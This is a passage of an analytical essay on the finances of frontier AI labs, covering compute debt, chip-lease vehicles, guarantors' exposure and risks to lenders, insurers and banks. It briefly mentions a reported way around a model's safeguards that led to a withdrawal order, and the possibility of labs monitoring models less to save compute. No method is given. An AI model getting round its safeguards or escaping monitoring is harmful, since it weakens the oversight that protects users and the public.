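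Suppliers and lenders do not seem to have been deterred. Anthropic kept signing large compute agreements after June, and in October investors agreed to a second chip financing in which Broadcom supported a smaller share of the debt. The investors may have charged more for the extra risk. Lenders could also have tightened the terms without outsiders knowing, because the loan agreements are private.

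Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers, may have helped bring about the withdrawal. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the order came after Amazon's chief executive told the White House about a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. If this account is right, Amazon raised an alarm about an Anthropic product despite having a great deal of money at stake in Anthropic's sales.

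Fear of losing revenue may also make labs slower to release models. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model, because a similar order could cost it billions. His forecasts deserve some caution, since he also expected Anthropic and the government to resolve their dispute within 48 hours, and it took them nearly three weeks. But his reasoning matches the calculation above, in which a withdrawal costs far more than a delay.

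The June interruption is better evidence of what an interruption costs a lab than of whether a lab would choose one. In June, an outside authority removed a model that was already on sale. The essay distinguishes this from a deliberate pause, in which a lab would stop before building or releasing its next model, under a rule it had accepted in advance. Even if Anthropic found the interruption easy to survive, it might be unwilling to impose a longer one on itself.

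### OpenAI's losses and its pause

If fixed payments push labs to hurry, they should push OpenAI harder than Anthropic. OpenAI's suppliers have announced more than $700 billion of contracts with it. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in about $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, almost unchanged in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

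Yet OpenAI slowed down in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's reasons were an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI said the stricter security rules that followed caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but it didn't give a figure for the cost.

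This is the best evidence that a lab with very large commitments can still stop, but it has limits. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares and had reasons to appear responsible, and no outsider has published a check on how much work stopped. Two weeks is also much shorter than the three-month delay in the example.

OpenAI may not have had much choice, either. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The August pause is therefore better evidence that a written rule can hold when a lab has bills to pay than it is of voluntary restraint. However, OpenAI allowed some Astra training to continue under the tighter controls.

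### What the labs' safety policies leave out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the lab's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, does not mention debt, leases or compute payments. It acknowledges commercial pressure in general terms, saying that the lab's safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities," and it discusses rival labs at length.

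Anthropic also cited its rivals as the reason for loosening the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions implied that the lab would pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic now says that if one careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. It commits to delay only if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

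*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* suggests that money mattered more than Anthropic admits, and points out that the lab dropped its commitment in the same month that it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. But the $30 billion came from selling shares, so the timing points at most to pressure from investors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more sympathetic. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice. That reasoning applies whether the constraint was competition, investors or compute bills.

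Anthropic may soon have to apply the new version. The amended prospectus includes a warning that the lab "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically faster AI progress caused by AI itself, Rijo reports. At that threshold, Anthropic plans much stronger security, detailed records of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports. It would have to delay a model only if one of the two situations also applied. Anthropic could therefore reach the threshold in the same year as $70.7 billion of payments without having to slow down.

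The policy has one provision that could catch a dangerous financial term. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews "major contracts" for consistency with the policy. Anthropic gives deployment partnerships as the example and does not say whether the officer reviews leases or supplier financing. Google's right to tie part of its funding to revenue targets would be worth reviewing, because it rewards fast sales more directly than a fixed rent does, and releasing new models is an obvious way to reach the targets.

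OpenAI's framework also lets executives weigh commercial interests. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, but company leaders can reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The framework's five tests for choosing which dangers to track concern the dangers themselves, such as their severity and plausibility. Its explicit concession is to competition, as OpenAI said it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if another lab had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025).

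No section heading in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about managing severe risks, concerns finance. Omissions like these are weak evidence, because payments may have little influence on release decisions, or the labs may have seen no reason to mention them.

### What departing safety staff said

Several people who worked on safety inside the labs, and saw decisions that outsiders cannot, left in the autumn of 2026 with complaints. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). OpenAI replied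 that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

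This testimony supports the view that commercial interests put pressure on safety work, but the reported complaints are about culture and priorities, not financing specifically. A company's "interests" could include its compute bills, its share listing, its position against rivals, or its wish to avoid embarrassment. People who resign in protest are also likely to be the most worried staff.

Debt could matter even though safety researchers have not complained about it, because they may never see the contracts. Any who do see them have a strong reason to keep quiet after OpenAI dismissed three of their colleagues in a dispute over sensitive information. The three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

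### Pressure that would not change a release date

A lab under financial pressure has easier options than releasing a model early, such as enforcing its rules less strictly. Customers whom Anthropic had flagged for breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). At the third quarter's revenue rate, that would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter. Anthropic told investors that stricter enforcement could slow its growth. Some of these customers may have broken commercial terms that have little to do with safety, so the figure is an upper limit on what Anthropic earned from dangerous use.

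Labs could also save computing power by monitoring their models less. OpenAI estimates that its new system for monitoring models during training and testing uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. If chips are scarce, a lab that monitors less can serve more customers, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that markets reward restraint they can see, which is a reason to expect labs to cut precautions that outsiders can't see. When Anthropic refused in February to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, it lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions in revenue were at risk. By the end of May, its valuation had risen from $380 billion to $965 billion. The refusal caused at most part of that increase, and perhaps none, but it did not ruin the company.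 Nobody outside a lab sees a decision to run another month of tests before a training run, so no customer pays extra for it.

The Pentagon dispute is still good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for a safety position, but it happened before Anthropic took on most of its current commitments.

### Can the labs afford to wait?

Anthropic, at least, has enough money for now to delay one model by three months. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Anthropic (2026) announced that its share sale in November raised another $91.6 billion before fees, and that seven technology companies, including Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought a further $26.0 billion of shares. The total is about $264 billion, almost four times the compute payments due in the year to September 2027. Even with no revenue, Anthropic could meet its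 compute payments into 2029 if it had no other costs and its credit line stayed open.

Anthropic also seems to have more customers than it can serve. It has been buying costly short-term compute, which it would have little reason to do if many of its chips were idle. A lab that can sell everything its chips produce does not need a new model to fill its data centres. New models do not always increase revenue, either. Anthropic said price cuts on new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

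But a shortage of chips also makes safety work more expensive, because the lab could rent the same chip time to customers. If demand fell after the long-term leases began, the lab would have idle chips that it had to pay for anyway, so testing would cost very little extra, but the lab would also be desperate for revenue. It is therefore hard to say whether a boom or a slump is better for safety work.

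Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic tries to avoid this pressure by planning around a low-growth scenario. The company has to arrange capacity years before it knows what the capacity will earn. If it orders too little, customers go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it cannot pay, EconoTimes reports. A lab that planned this way could delay a model and still pay its bills in most cases, but nobody outside Anthropic can check which forecast it used for the contracts it has signed since then.

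Some contracts also have exit clauses, such as the 90-day notice clause in the original SpaceX agreement. These would help more in a long downturn than in the next year, since nearly all the payments due by September 2027 are firm.

The most serious reply is that labs would hurry even without debt. Both companies' safety policies mention competition, but neither mentions debt. Shareholders also have their own expectations. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. The essay cites a calculation by the data firm PitchBook that Anthropic's valuation in the spring made sense only if its revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, well above the roughly $213 billion a year that would cover its compute payments from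 late 2027 to 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but they suggest that the valuation required more revenue than the payments did.

Anthropic has some protection from shareholder pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic's prospectus. The board can therefore disappoint investors for the sake of safety and remain in office. But Anthropic must still pay its landlords and chip lessors, who do not have to excuse a missed payment because the company put safety first.

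## What happens to the lenders if a lab stops paying?

Anthropic is unlikely to miss a payment soon, given the cash it raised in November. But the lenders to its June chip-financing vehicle need it to keep paying until the early 2030s. If it stopped, they would depend first on what the racks could be leased or sold for, and then on Broadcom.

### A default, step by step

In the earlier illustration, the vehicle borrows all $30 billion of its senior debt on one day and repays it in five equal yearly payments of about $7.1 billion. If Anthropic defaulted just after the second payment, the vehicle would still owe $19 billion to the senior lenders, who hold the A1 and A2 notes. If it had been repaying the junior B notes on the same schedule, it would owe their holders another $2.9 billion.

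The vehicle has no other customer, so if Anthropic stopped paying rent, the vehicle could not pay its lenders until somebody replaced that income. The lease may give Anthropic extra time to pay, but its terms are private. If Anthropic filed for bankruptcy, American law would let it choose, for each lease, whether to make up the missed payments and keep the equipment or hand the equipment back. A lab that still had customers would probably keep the chips it needed to serve them. The lenders face more risk from a lab that has lost its customers or rented far more chips than it can use.

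Broadcom then has to choose between taking over the lease and having the racks sold. If it arranges a sale for $12 billion, all of that goes to the senior lenders, and Broadcom pays them the remaining $7 billion they are owed. The junior lenders get nothing from the sale. The table gives the result for other sale prices, in billions of dollars.

| Racks sell for | Senior lenders get from the sale | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders get | Owner gets |
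|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 | 19 | 0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The racks cost about $35 billion. The junior lenders would get nothing unless the racks sold for more than 54 percent of that. They would be repaid in full at about 63 percent.

Broadcom's $29 billion cap makes no difference in any of these cases, because Broadcom would owe only $19 billion even if the racks were worthless. The $29 billion is a maximum rather than a forecast because, as Cape Fear Advisors point out, accounting rules require a guarantor to report the most it could pay before subtracting anything it might recover.

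Broadcom might do better by taking over the lease. It would owe three more payments, about $21.2 billion in all, but it could rent the racks to someone else. On these figures, taking over the lease beats a $12 billion sale if another customer pays more than about $4.5 billion a year for three years, or 63 percent of what Anthropic was paying.

Broadcom's choice matters most to the junior lenders. If it took over the whole lease, they might still be paid from the rent, although it is unclear from the public documents whether Broadcom would have to pay their part of it. Broadcom has promised the junior lenders nothing, so it has no reason to consider them when it decides. After a sale, the vehicle could still claim unpaid rent from Anthropic in bankruptcy, but Broadcom would probably also have a claim on that money because it would have covered the shortfall.

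Anthropic could also run short of cash long before it missed a payment. It can pay chip rent with up to $42 billion of notes, which are loans from Broadcom, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. The loans make a missed payment less likely but a default much more expensive for Broadcom, the guarantor. If Anthropic could use the notes for the June racks and paid both years' senior rent with them, it would owe Broadcom about $14.8 billion at the time of the default, at the 9 percent interest that Rijo found in the exhibits. Broadcom would then have $21.8 billion at stake, including its $7 billion guarantee.

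### What would the racks sell for?

No public filing gives a resale value for the racks, so outsiders have to guess from the prices of other AI chips, usually Nvidia's H100. *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs* (Feeley, 2026) reports that renting an H100 cost about $8 an hour in the summer of 2023, $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. The first price is for on-demand rental and the other two are for one-year contracts, so the comparison exaggerates the fall. Feeley puts the like-for-like fall at about 57 percent between late 2023 and October 2025. The price then rose 38 percent in five months, so a smooth curve would misrepresent how it has changed.

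Companies that own chips have to choose a curve anyway, because depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over its expected working life. CoreWeave uses six years. Nebius, which also rents out AI chips, used four years until January 2026 and now uses five. Assuming a longer life raises reported profit because less of the cost counts in each year.

Whether the racks lose their value over four years or six would make a large difference to Anthropic's lenders. The table shows, in billions of dollars, what racks costing $35 billion would be worth after each payment if they lost value evenly over four, five or six years, and what the vehicle would then owe its senior lenders.

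| Payments made | Senior debt left | Racks, four-year life | Racks, five-year life | Racks, six-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 29.2 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 17.5 | 21.0 | 23.3 |
| 3 | 13.0 | 8.8 | 14.0 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 0 | 7.0 | 11.7 |

If the racks last five years, they are always worth slightly more than the senior debt. If they last six, the junior lenders are safe too. If they last four, they are worth less than the senior debt from the second payment onwards, and Broadcom would have to cover a shortfall that reaches $6.7 billion after the fourth payment. If their value fell 57 percent in two years, as the H100's rental price did, they would be worth about $15 billion, and a default would cost Broadcom about $4 billion.

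Cape Fear Advisors' *CoreWeave, Twenty-Seven Years* takes the most pessimistic view of chip owners. It calculates that CoreWeave's machines would have to run for 27 years to pay for themselves and their financing. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's operations produced $968 million in cash before changes in working capital, and it spent $7.7 billion on equipment. A calculation from one quarter probably overstates the time needed, because a company growing that fast has paid for many machines that are not yet earning. The 27-year figure is a reasonable warning that CoreWeave depends on new borrowing, but it is weak evidence about how long a chip stays useful.

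Evidence from the H100 may also overstate the resale value of Anthropic's racks, because thousands of companies can use an H100 and very few could use a gigawatt of TPUs. Broadcom also develops chips with OpenAI and Meta, but each lab wants a design suited to its own work, according to AlphaSense's *Broadcom Inc Earnings*. A rival that bought Anthropic's racks would have to adapt its software to them. Google is the obvious buyer, since it already rents TPUs to customers, but it would know it had little competition.

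Google would have a reason to be generous, however, because it backs Fluidstack's rent. If the racks left the buildings, Fluidstack would lose the income it uses to pay that rent. A buyer who left the racks in place would also not need to find another site with a gigawatt of spare power. The easiest rescue would be for Google to take over both the racks and the buildings, though no publicly known agreement obliges it to buy the racks.

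The supply of used TPUs could be much larger by the time anyone had to sell. According to AlphaSense's summary of Broadcom's plans, Anthropic will deploy 1 gigawatt of one generation of TPU in 2026, 5 gigawatts of a newer one in 2027 and another 10 gigawatts in 2028. If Anthropic failed in the middle of 2028, the racks from the June deal would compete for buyers with at least five times as much newer equipment, and might sell for less than $12 billion.

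### Loans that outlast the contracts

A common weakness in AI infrastructure financing is a maturity mismatch, meaning that the debt runs longer than the contracts that bring in the money to repay it. Hyperion is an extreme case, because its bonds run until 2049 but Meta can leave its leases after four years. Anthropic's chip vehicle avoids this mismatch, because five years of rent repay all its senior debt.

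CoreWeave accepted a smaller mismatch in August 2026, when it arranged a $2.6 billion loan that matures in September 2031 but is backed by customer contracts averaging about three years. CoreWeave's earlier loans of this kind generally relied on contracts that lasted as long as the debt, according to TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

Suppose CoreWeave borrows the full amount at 9 percent, about its average cost of debt in early 2026, and repays it in five equal yearly payments. When the average contract ends after three years, it still owes about $1.2 billion, or 45 percent of the loan. Repayment then depends on customers renewing, or new ones renting the three-year-old chips at a decent price. The lenders may have insisted on faster repayment during the contracts, which would shrink that balance.

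CoreWeave presents the loan as a sign that lenders have confidence in the long-term value of its equipment. There is some truth in this, since the lenders chose to lend for five years against three years of income, but they charged more for doing so. The loan's interest rate is 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans. A CoreWeave loan from March, which relied on a single customer with strong credit, had a rate 2.25 points above SOFR, and the next loan's rate was 4.5 points above SOFR.

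In *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt*, Friedman finds that the first two loans are four notches apart in credit rating, even though their structures are much the same. Feeley reasonably concludes that lenders care more about the customer's promise to pay than about the chips. The August loan is harder to interpret because its customers have weak credit ratings or none, and their contracts are also shorter. Either difference could explain the extra percentage point of interest.

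A lab's obligations can also outlast its equipment. Some of Anthropic's power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub. If Anthropic failed, its power suppliers would claim money too, possibly for many more years of payments than the chip lenders. A long power contract might still help whoever took over the racks, since they would need the electricity.

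### Guarantors who profit from the same boom

A guarantee is worth most to a lender when the guarantor's finances are unrelated to the borrower's. Broadcom, Google and Nvidia all sell to the industry whose debts they support, so a slump that stopped a lab from paying would also hurt them. Lenders call this wrong-way risk, the risk that a guarantor is weakest when they call on its guarantee.

Broadcom has the most of this risk relative to its size. Semiconductors brought in 68 percent of its revenue in the quarter to early May 2026, and AlphaSense expects Anthropic to be its largest customer for custom AI chips in 2027 and 2028. Broadcom had also committed to buy $128.1 billion of goods and services, mostly inventory, nearly all of it in its next two financial years. If Anthropic collapsed in a general slump, Broadcom would lose a major customer, have to pay suppliers for parts it might struggle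 to sell, and owe money under its guarantees. It could also lose what it had lent Anthropic through the notes.

Broadcom can afford one bad deal. Broadcom (2026) reported $13.7 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, for the quarter to early August. The $7 billion shortfall in the example would take about half of that. The most Broadcom could owe under the June and October guarantees combined, about $72.5 billion, would take more than a year of cash flow at that rate, and a slump would reduce the rate.

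Broadcom's exposure could grow a lot. If it backed the whole 20-gigawatt platform that Apollo (2026) announced in June as generously as it backed the first gigawatt or so, the maximum would be around $580 billion, more than ten years of its free cash flow at the current rate. Repayments on the early racks would keep the actual exposure lower. Broadcom warns investors that backstops could increase its fixed obligations and reduce its flexibility.

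Google's position is safer. It would lose money on chip sales and on its stake in Anthropic, which Cape Fear Advisors put at roughly 14 percent, and it would have to support Fluidstack's rent. But Anthropic accounts for only about 4 percent of Alphabet's revenue, and most of the rest comes from businesses such as advertising that do not depend on Anthropic.

Meta is both the tenant and the guarantor of its vehicles, so its guarantees protect bondholders if Meta leaves a campus but not if it becomes insolvent. Feeley reports that Meta's maximum loss on data-centre ventures outside its accounts had risen to $68.4 billion by the end of September 2026, including $41.5 billion of residual value guarantees.

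### Nvidia's promise to OpenAI's landlord

In August 2026, Nvidia made the largest single promise, which supports leases at a campus in Piketon, Ohio. SB Energy, the developer, will rent about 4.25 gigawatts of data centres there to OpenAI for 20 years. TheEnergyMag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* reports that Nvidia caps its liability across the project's guarantees at $105 billion. With a few exceptions, the campus will use only Nvidia's equipment. Nvidia had also guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of other cloud companies' lease obligations, so its total exposure came to $108.5 billion.

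*Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that Nvidia had reduced its planned commitment from as much as $250 billion. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, reportedly made the cut after resisting Jensen Huang's increasingly ambitious deals. Huang has since lost his job, and Kress is now interim chief executive.

In November, Kress said the Ohio guarantee takes effect only once the project's financing, land, power and chip purchases are under way. If the project stalls earlier, Nvidia owes nothing, even to lenders who had assumed it would protect them from the start. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that she called this a clarification of existing terms, not a change of policy, and said Nvidia would look closely at which companies it helps.

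Nvidia's promise also covers only the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*). If OpenAI defaulted and the buildings were still worth the agreed amount, Nvidia would pay nothing, and the landlord might go without rent while it looked for a new tenant. Any payment is therefore likely to be far below $105 billion, since buildings with a power supply should hold their value better than chips. Nvidia's exposure also falls as OpenAI pays its rent, according to Hudson Labs.

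OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays. This promise could have value if OpenAI left the campus while it could still pay its debts, so Feeley is a little harsh in dismissing it as valuable only if nobody ever needs it. But if OpenAI were insolvent, Nvidia would probably recover very little.

By 25 October, the ceiling on Nvidia's guarantees had risen to $118 billion, and Nvidia had paid nothing under them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). At most $13 billion of that ceiling is for anyone other than OpenAI's landlord, so the ceiling cannot include the $125 billion that Huang said Nvidia had the option to support on its new lending platforms.

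Nvidia could pay the full $118 billion out of less than two quarters of profit at its latest rate. But $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue for the quarter came from data centres, according to Nvidia. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company also has about $540 billion of commitments to suppliers and customers. According to Jon Peddie Research, Nvidia has signed data-centre leases of about 15 years that it expects to pass on to other companies. If nobody wants them, Nvidia will have to pay the rent itself.

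### Why lenders lend anyway

Lenders to Anthropic's chip vehicle know all this and still committed $34.5 billion. Their best argument for lending is that the debt shrinks every year. With no revenue, Anthropic would run out of cash and credit in 2029, and by then the senior debt in the illustration would be down to $13 billion. The lenders also release the money only as racks arrive.

A guarantor can be useful even if it depends on AI, as long as it is financially stronger than the lab. Epoch AI points out that Broadcom and Google have longer records and more sources of income than Anthropic, so lenders have more evidence that they will pay. A cap on the guarantee limits what lenders can claim but makes the guarantor more likely to survive paying.

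The vehicles protect lenders well against the failure of one lab, but much less well against a general slump. If Anthropic lost its customers to OpenAI, or a government ordered its models off the market, other companies would still want computing power. Google could probably use the racks, and Broadcom's other customers would keep buying. If the whole industry shrank, the racks would lose value at the same time as the guarantors weakened and replacement tenants became harder to find.

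Scarce power helps lenders that financed data center buildings. A site with a large grid connection and permits can save a new tenant years of waiting, so it should be easier to find a new user for the site than for a used rack of servers. But power is scarce mainly because AI companies want so much of it, so a slump in AI demand would take away some of that advantage.

The junior lenders earn 2.75 points more interest than the A2 holders, which gives a rough idea of how much risk investors see. If the junior lenders would lose everything in a default, the extra interest compensates for about a 2.5 percent chance of default each year, or 12 percent over five years. If they expected to get half their money back, it would compensate for about 5 percent a year. Some of the extra interest must compensate them for holding notes that are hard to sell, so investors probably think the risk is lower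 than these figures.

### What has gone wrong so far

The signs of strain that Feeley collected in October 2026 included no defaults, but the record is short, and few of these tenants have had to pay rent during a bad year for AI. Anthropic's racks only began arriving in mid-2026, and the first of OpenAI's Ohio leases should start in Nvidia's 2029 financial year.

Lenders have become choosier with weaker borrowers. In one recent deal, a CoreWeave borrower paid more interest and also sold its debt for only 96 or 97 cents on the dollar, according to the research firm Octus, which Feeley cites.

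The most serious dispute so far involves Oracle, which leases a New Mexico campus called Project Jupiter from a company owned by Blue Owl. Oracle has invoked force majeure, a clause that excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from carrying out a contract. If the two sides agree that delays in getting power qualify, Oracle could put off paying rent for up to three years. Oracle says force majeure notices are common and do not by themselves mean the project is late.

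Investors have taken it more seriously. The project's debt traded at about 90 cents on the dollar in September and has since fallen to about 80. Someone who bought at 80 would make 25 percent, plus interest, if the borrower repaid in full, so investors evidently see a real chance of a long wait or a loss.

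## Could losses spread through the financial system?

Anyone who bought Project Jupiter's debt at full price has lost about a fifth of the money on paper, and there is no sign that the loss has hurt anyone else. Whether a bigger loss would stay with the lenders depends a lot on how they raised their own money. A lender that has borrowed heavily can fail, and one whose investors can ask for their cash back may have to sell whatever it can, which lowers the price of assets unrelated to AI.

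### Who holds the debt

The US Federal Reserve first looked closely at data-centre financing in its Financial Stability Report of 13 November 2026. It found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (BDCs) and other private lenders held the riskier slices of the debt, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. BDCs are American funds that lend to mid-sized companies, and many sell shares to ordinary savers. Banks and insurers have bought much of the safer debt, as they did in Anthropic's chip financing.

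Suppose a private-credit fund has $10 billion of loans, a third of them to AI vehicles. It raised $7 billion from investors and borrowed $3 billion from a bank. If the AI loans lose half their value, the fund's assets fall to about $8.3 billion. It can still repay the bank easily, but its investors have lost 24 percent. Now suppose a life insurer has $100 billion of assets, including $10 billion invested in funds like this one, and $8 billion of capital to absorb losses before they reach policyholders. The insurer would lose $2.4 billion, or 30 percent of its capital.

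The fund's finances in this example are realistic. *Private Credit, Balance Sheets and Financial Stability* reports that investors' money typically makes up 65 to 80 percent of a private-credit fund's assets, while American banks have equity of about 10 percent. A bank with the same loans would have lost all its equity. The fund survives because its investors absorb the loss, so the next question is whether they can afford it.

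BDCs can borrow more. Since 2018, American law has let them owe $2 for every $1 of shareholders' money, up from $1, according to *Private Credit Markets* (Zou, 2026), a survey of the research. A BDC at that limit, with a third of its loans in AI, would owe $4 for every $1 after the same slump. It might still repay its lenders, but it could not borrow to make new loans. Few BDCs are likely to reach that point, since one study in the survey found that they would have plenty of capital left even after a severe recession.

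A third is also a high figure for AI's share of the loans that private-credit funds hold today. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about $200 billion of AI loans, or about 9 percent of the $2.2 trillion that these funds manage, though that count is probably too low. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, found that AI accounted for more than a third of private-credit deals in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Global finance watchdog warns over private credit industry fuelling AI boom* (2026). Funds still hold loans from earlier years, so AI's share of their holdings is lower, but it will rise if new deals keep the 2025 mix.

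### How much the banks have at stake

In *Bank Lending to Private Credit*, Fed economists Berrospide, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that the credit lines the largest American banks give to BDCs and private debt funds grew from about $8 billion in 2013 to $95 billion in late 2024. According to Zou, the funds had drawn $56 billion of that, so they could still borrow another $39 billion, and would be most likely to do so in a bad year, when other money was scarce. Over five years the lines grew by 145 percent, while the banks' lending to ordinary companies grew by 14 percent.

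More recent figures are much larger, mainly because they cover more kinds of lending.

| Amount | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $95 billion | Late 2024 | Credit lines from the largest US banks to private debt funds and BDCs |
| $497 billion | Mid-2025 | Bank lending to private equity and private credit, estimated by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) |
| Close to $1 trillion | Autumn 2026 | The largest US banks' exposure to big technology firms, data-centre developers, AI vehicles, private credit and utilities |

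The IMF's estimate comes from Continuum Economics, a research firm that did not consider it a major problem for banks worldwide. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the Fed's total includes lending to companies as strong as Microsoft and to electricity companies that would have customers even without AI.

The Fed's figure also casts doubt on the secondhand estimate that banks hold $700 billion to $800 billion of the debt in AI vehicles. If the largest American banks held that much, it would leave little of their $1 trillion for technology companies, utilities and private-credit funds. Foreign banks, which by Zou's account arrange about 30 percent of the credit lines to BDCs, could explain part of the gap.

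A 10% loss on the $1 trillion would cost the banks about $100 billion. In the Fed's 2024 stress test, the largest banks absorbed hypothetical losses of nearly $685 billion and still met their minimum capital requirements, so an AI slump on its own would be unlikely to make them fail. A slump during a recession would be more dangerous, because the banks would also be losing money on mortgages, credit cards and office loans.

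### Insurers and pension savers

A loss on AI debt would hurt some life insurers more than banks. Private-credit firms such as Apollo own insurers that buy the notes the firms' vehicles issue, and the Fed considers leverage at the largest life insurers high by historical standards, according to a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026).

Insurers also depend heavily on credit ratings, because regulators require more capital against a bond with a lower rating. Suppose the rule is $1 of capital for every $100 of bonds rated A and $5 for every $100 of bonds rated BB. An insurer with $10 billion of A-rated data-centre notes needs $100 million of capital for them. If a rating agency cuts the rating to BB, the insurer needs $500 million, even though the borrower has not missed a payment. The insurer might then sell the notes to avoid raising the extra $400 million, or stop buying new ones.

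Much therefore depends on whether the original rating was right, and only one agency rated Hyperion's bonds. In June 2026, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which sets standards for US state insurance regulators, began asking whether the ratings on insurers' data-centre debt would hold up (Lucas, 2026, *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*).

In *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, the journalist David Dayen (2026) argues that private-equity firms can leave bad loans with the life insurers they own. If an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders. The firms do have an incentive to do this, but the result would not be a full bailout. Guaranty funds limit what each policyholder can recover, and they raise the money mainly by charging the surviving insurers, which in many states can deduct the charges from their taxes over several years. Taxpayers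 would therefore share the cost with other insurers and with policyholders who had large balances.

Life insurers are less exposed to runs than banks. A bank's depositors can withdraw their money today, while an insurer owes most of its annuities years from now, and customers who cash in early usually pay a penalty. Zou notes that the IMF has warned about a mismatch in which insurers' obligations last longer than the five to seven years for which private-credit funds typically invest. That mismatch creates a risk that insurers will have to reinvest at a lower rate, rather than a risk of a run.

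Pension funds are even safer from runs. If their AI investments did badly, the losses would show up slowly, as higher employer contributions or smaller pensions for savers whose benefits depend on investment returns.

### Three routes for trouble

In March 2026, three BIS economists wrote that the hyperscalers' "shadow borrowing" could transmit a shock through refinancing pressure on the borrowing vehicles, swings in private lenders' willingness to lend, and calls on guarantees. The note, by Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov (identified in Bloomberg Law's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks*, 2026), is a few paragraphs long and doesn't estimate how likely any of these is.

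A financing vehicle faces pressure to refinance when a loan falls due before the asset has paid for itself. The biggest vehicles have largely avoided this because they repay their debt gradually. CoreWeave is more exposed because its August loan runs longer than the customer contracts that back it.

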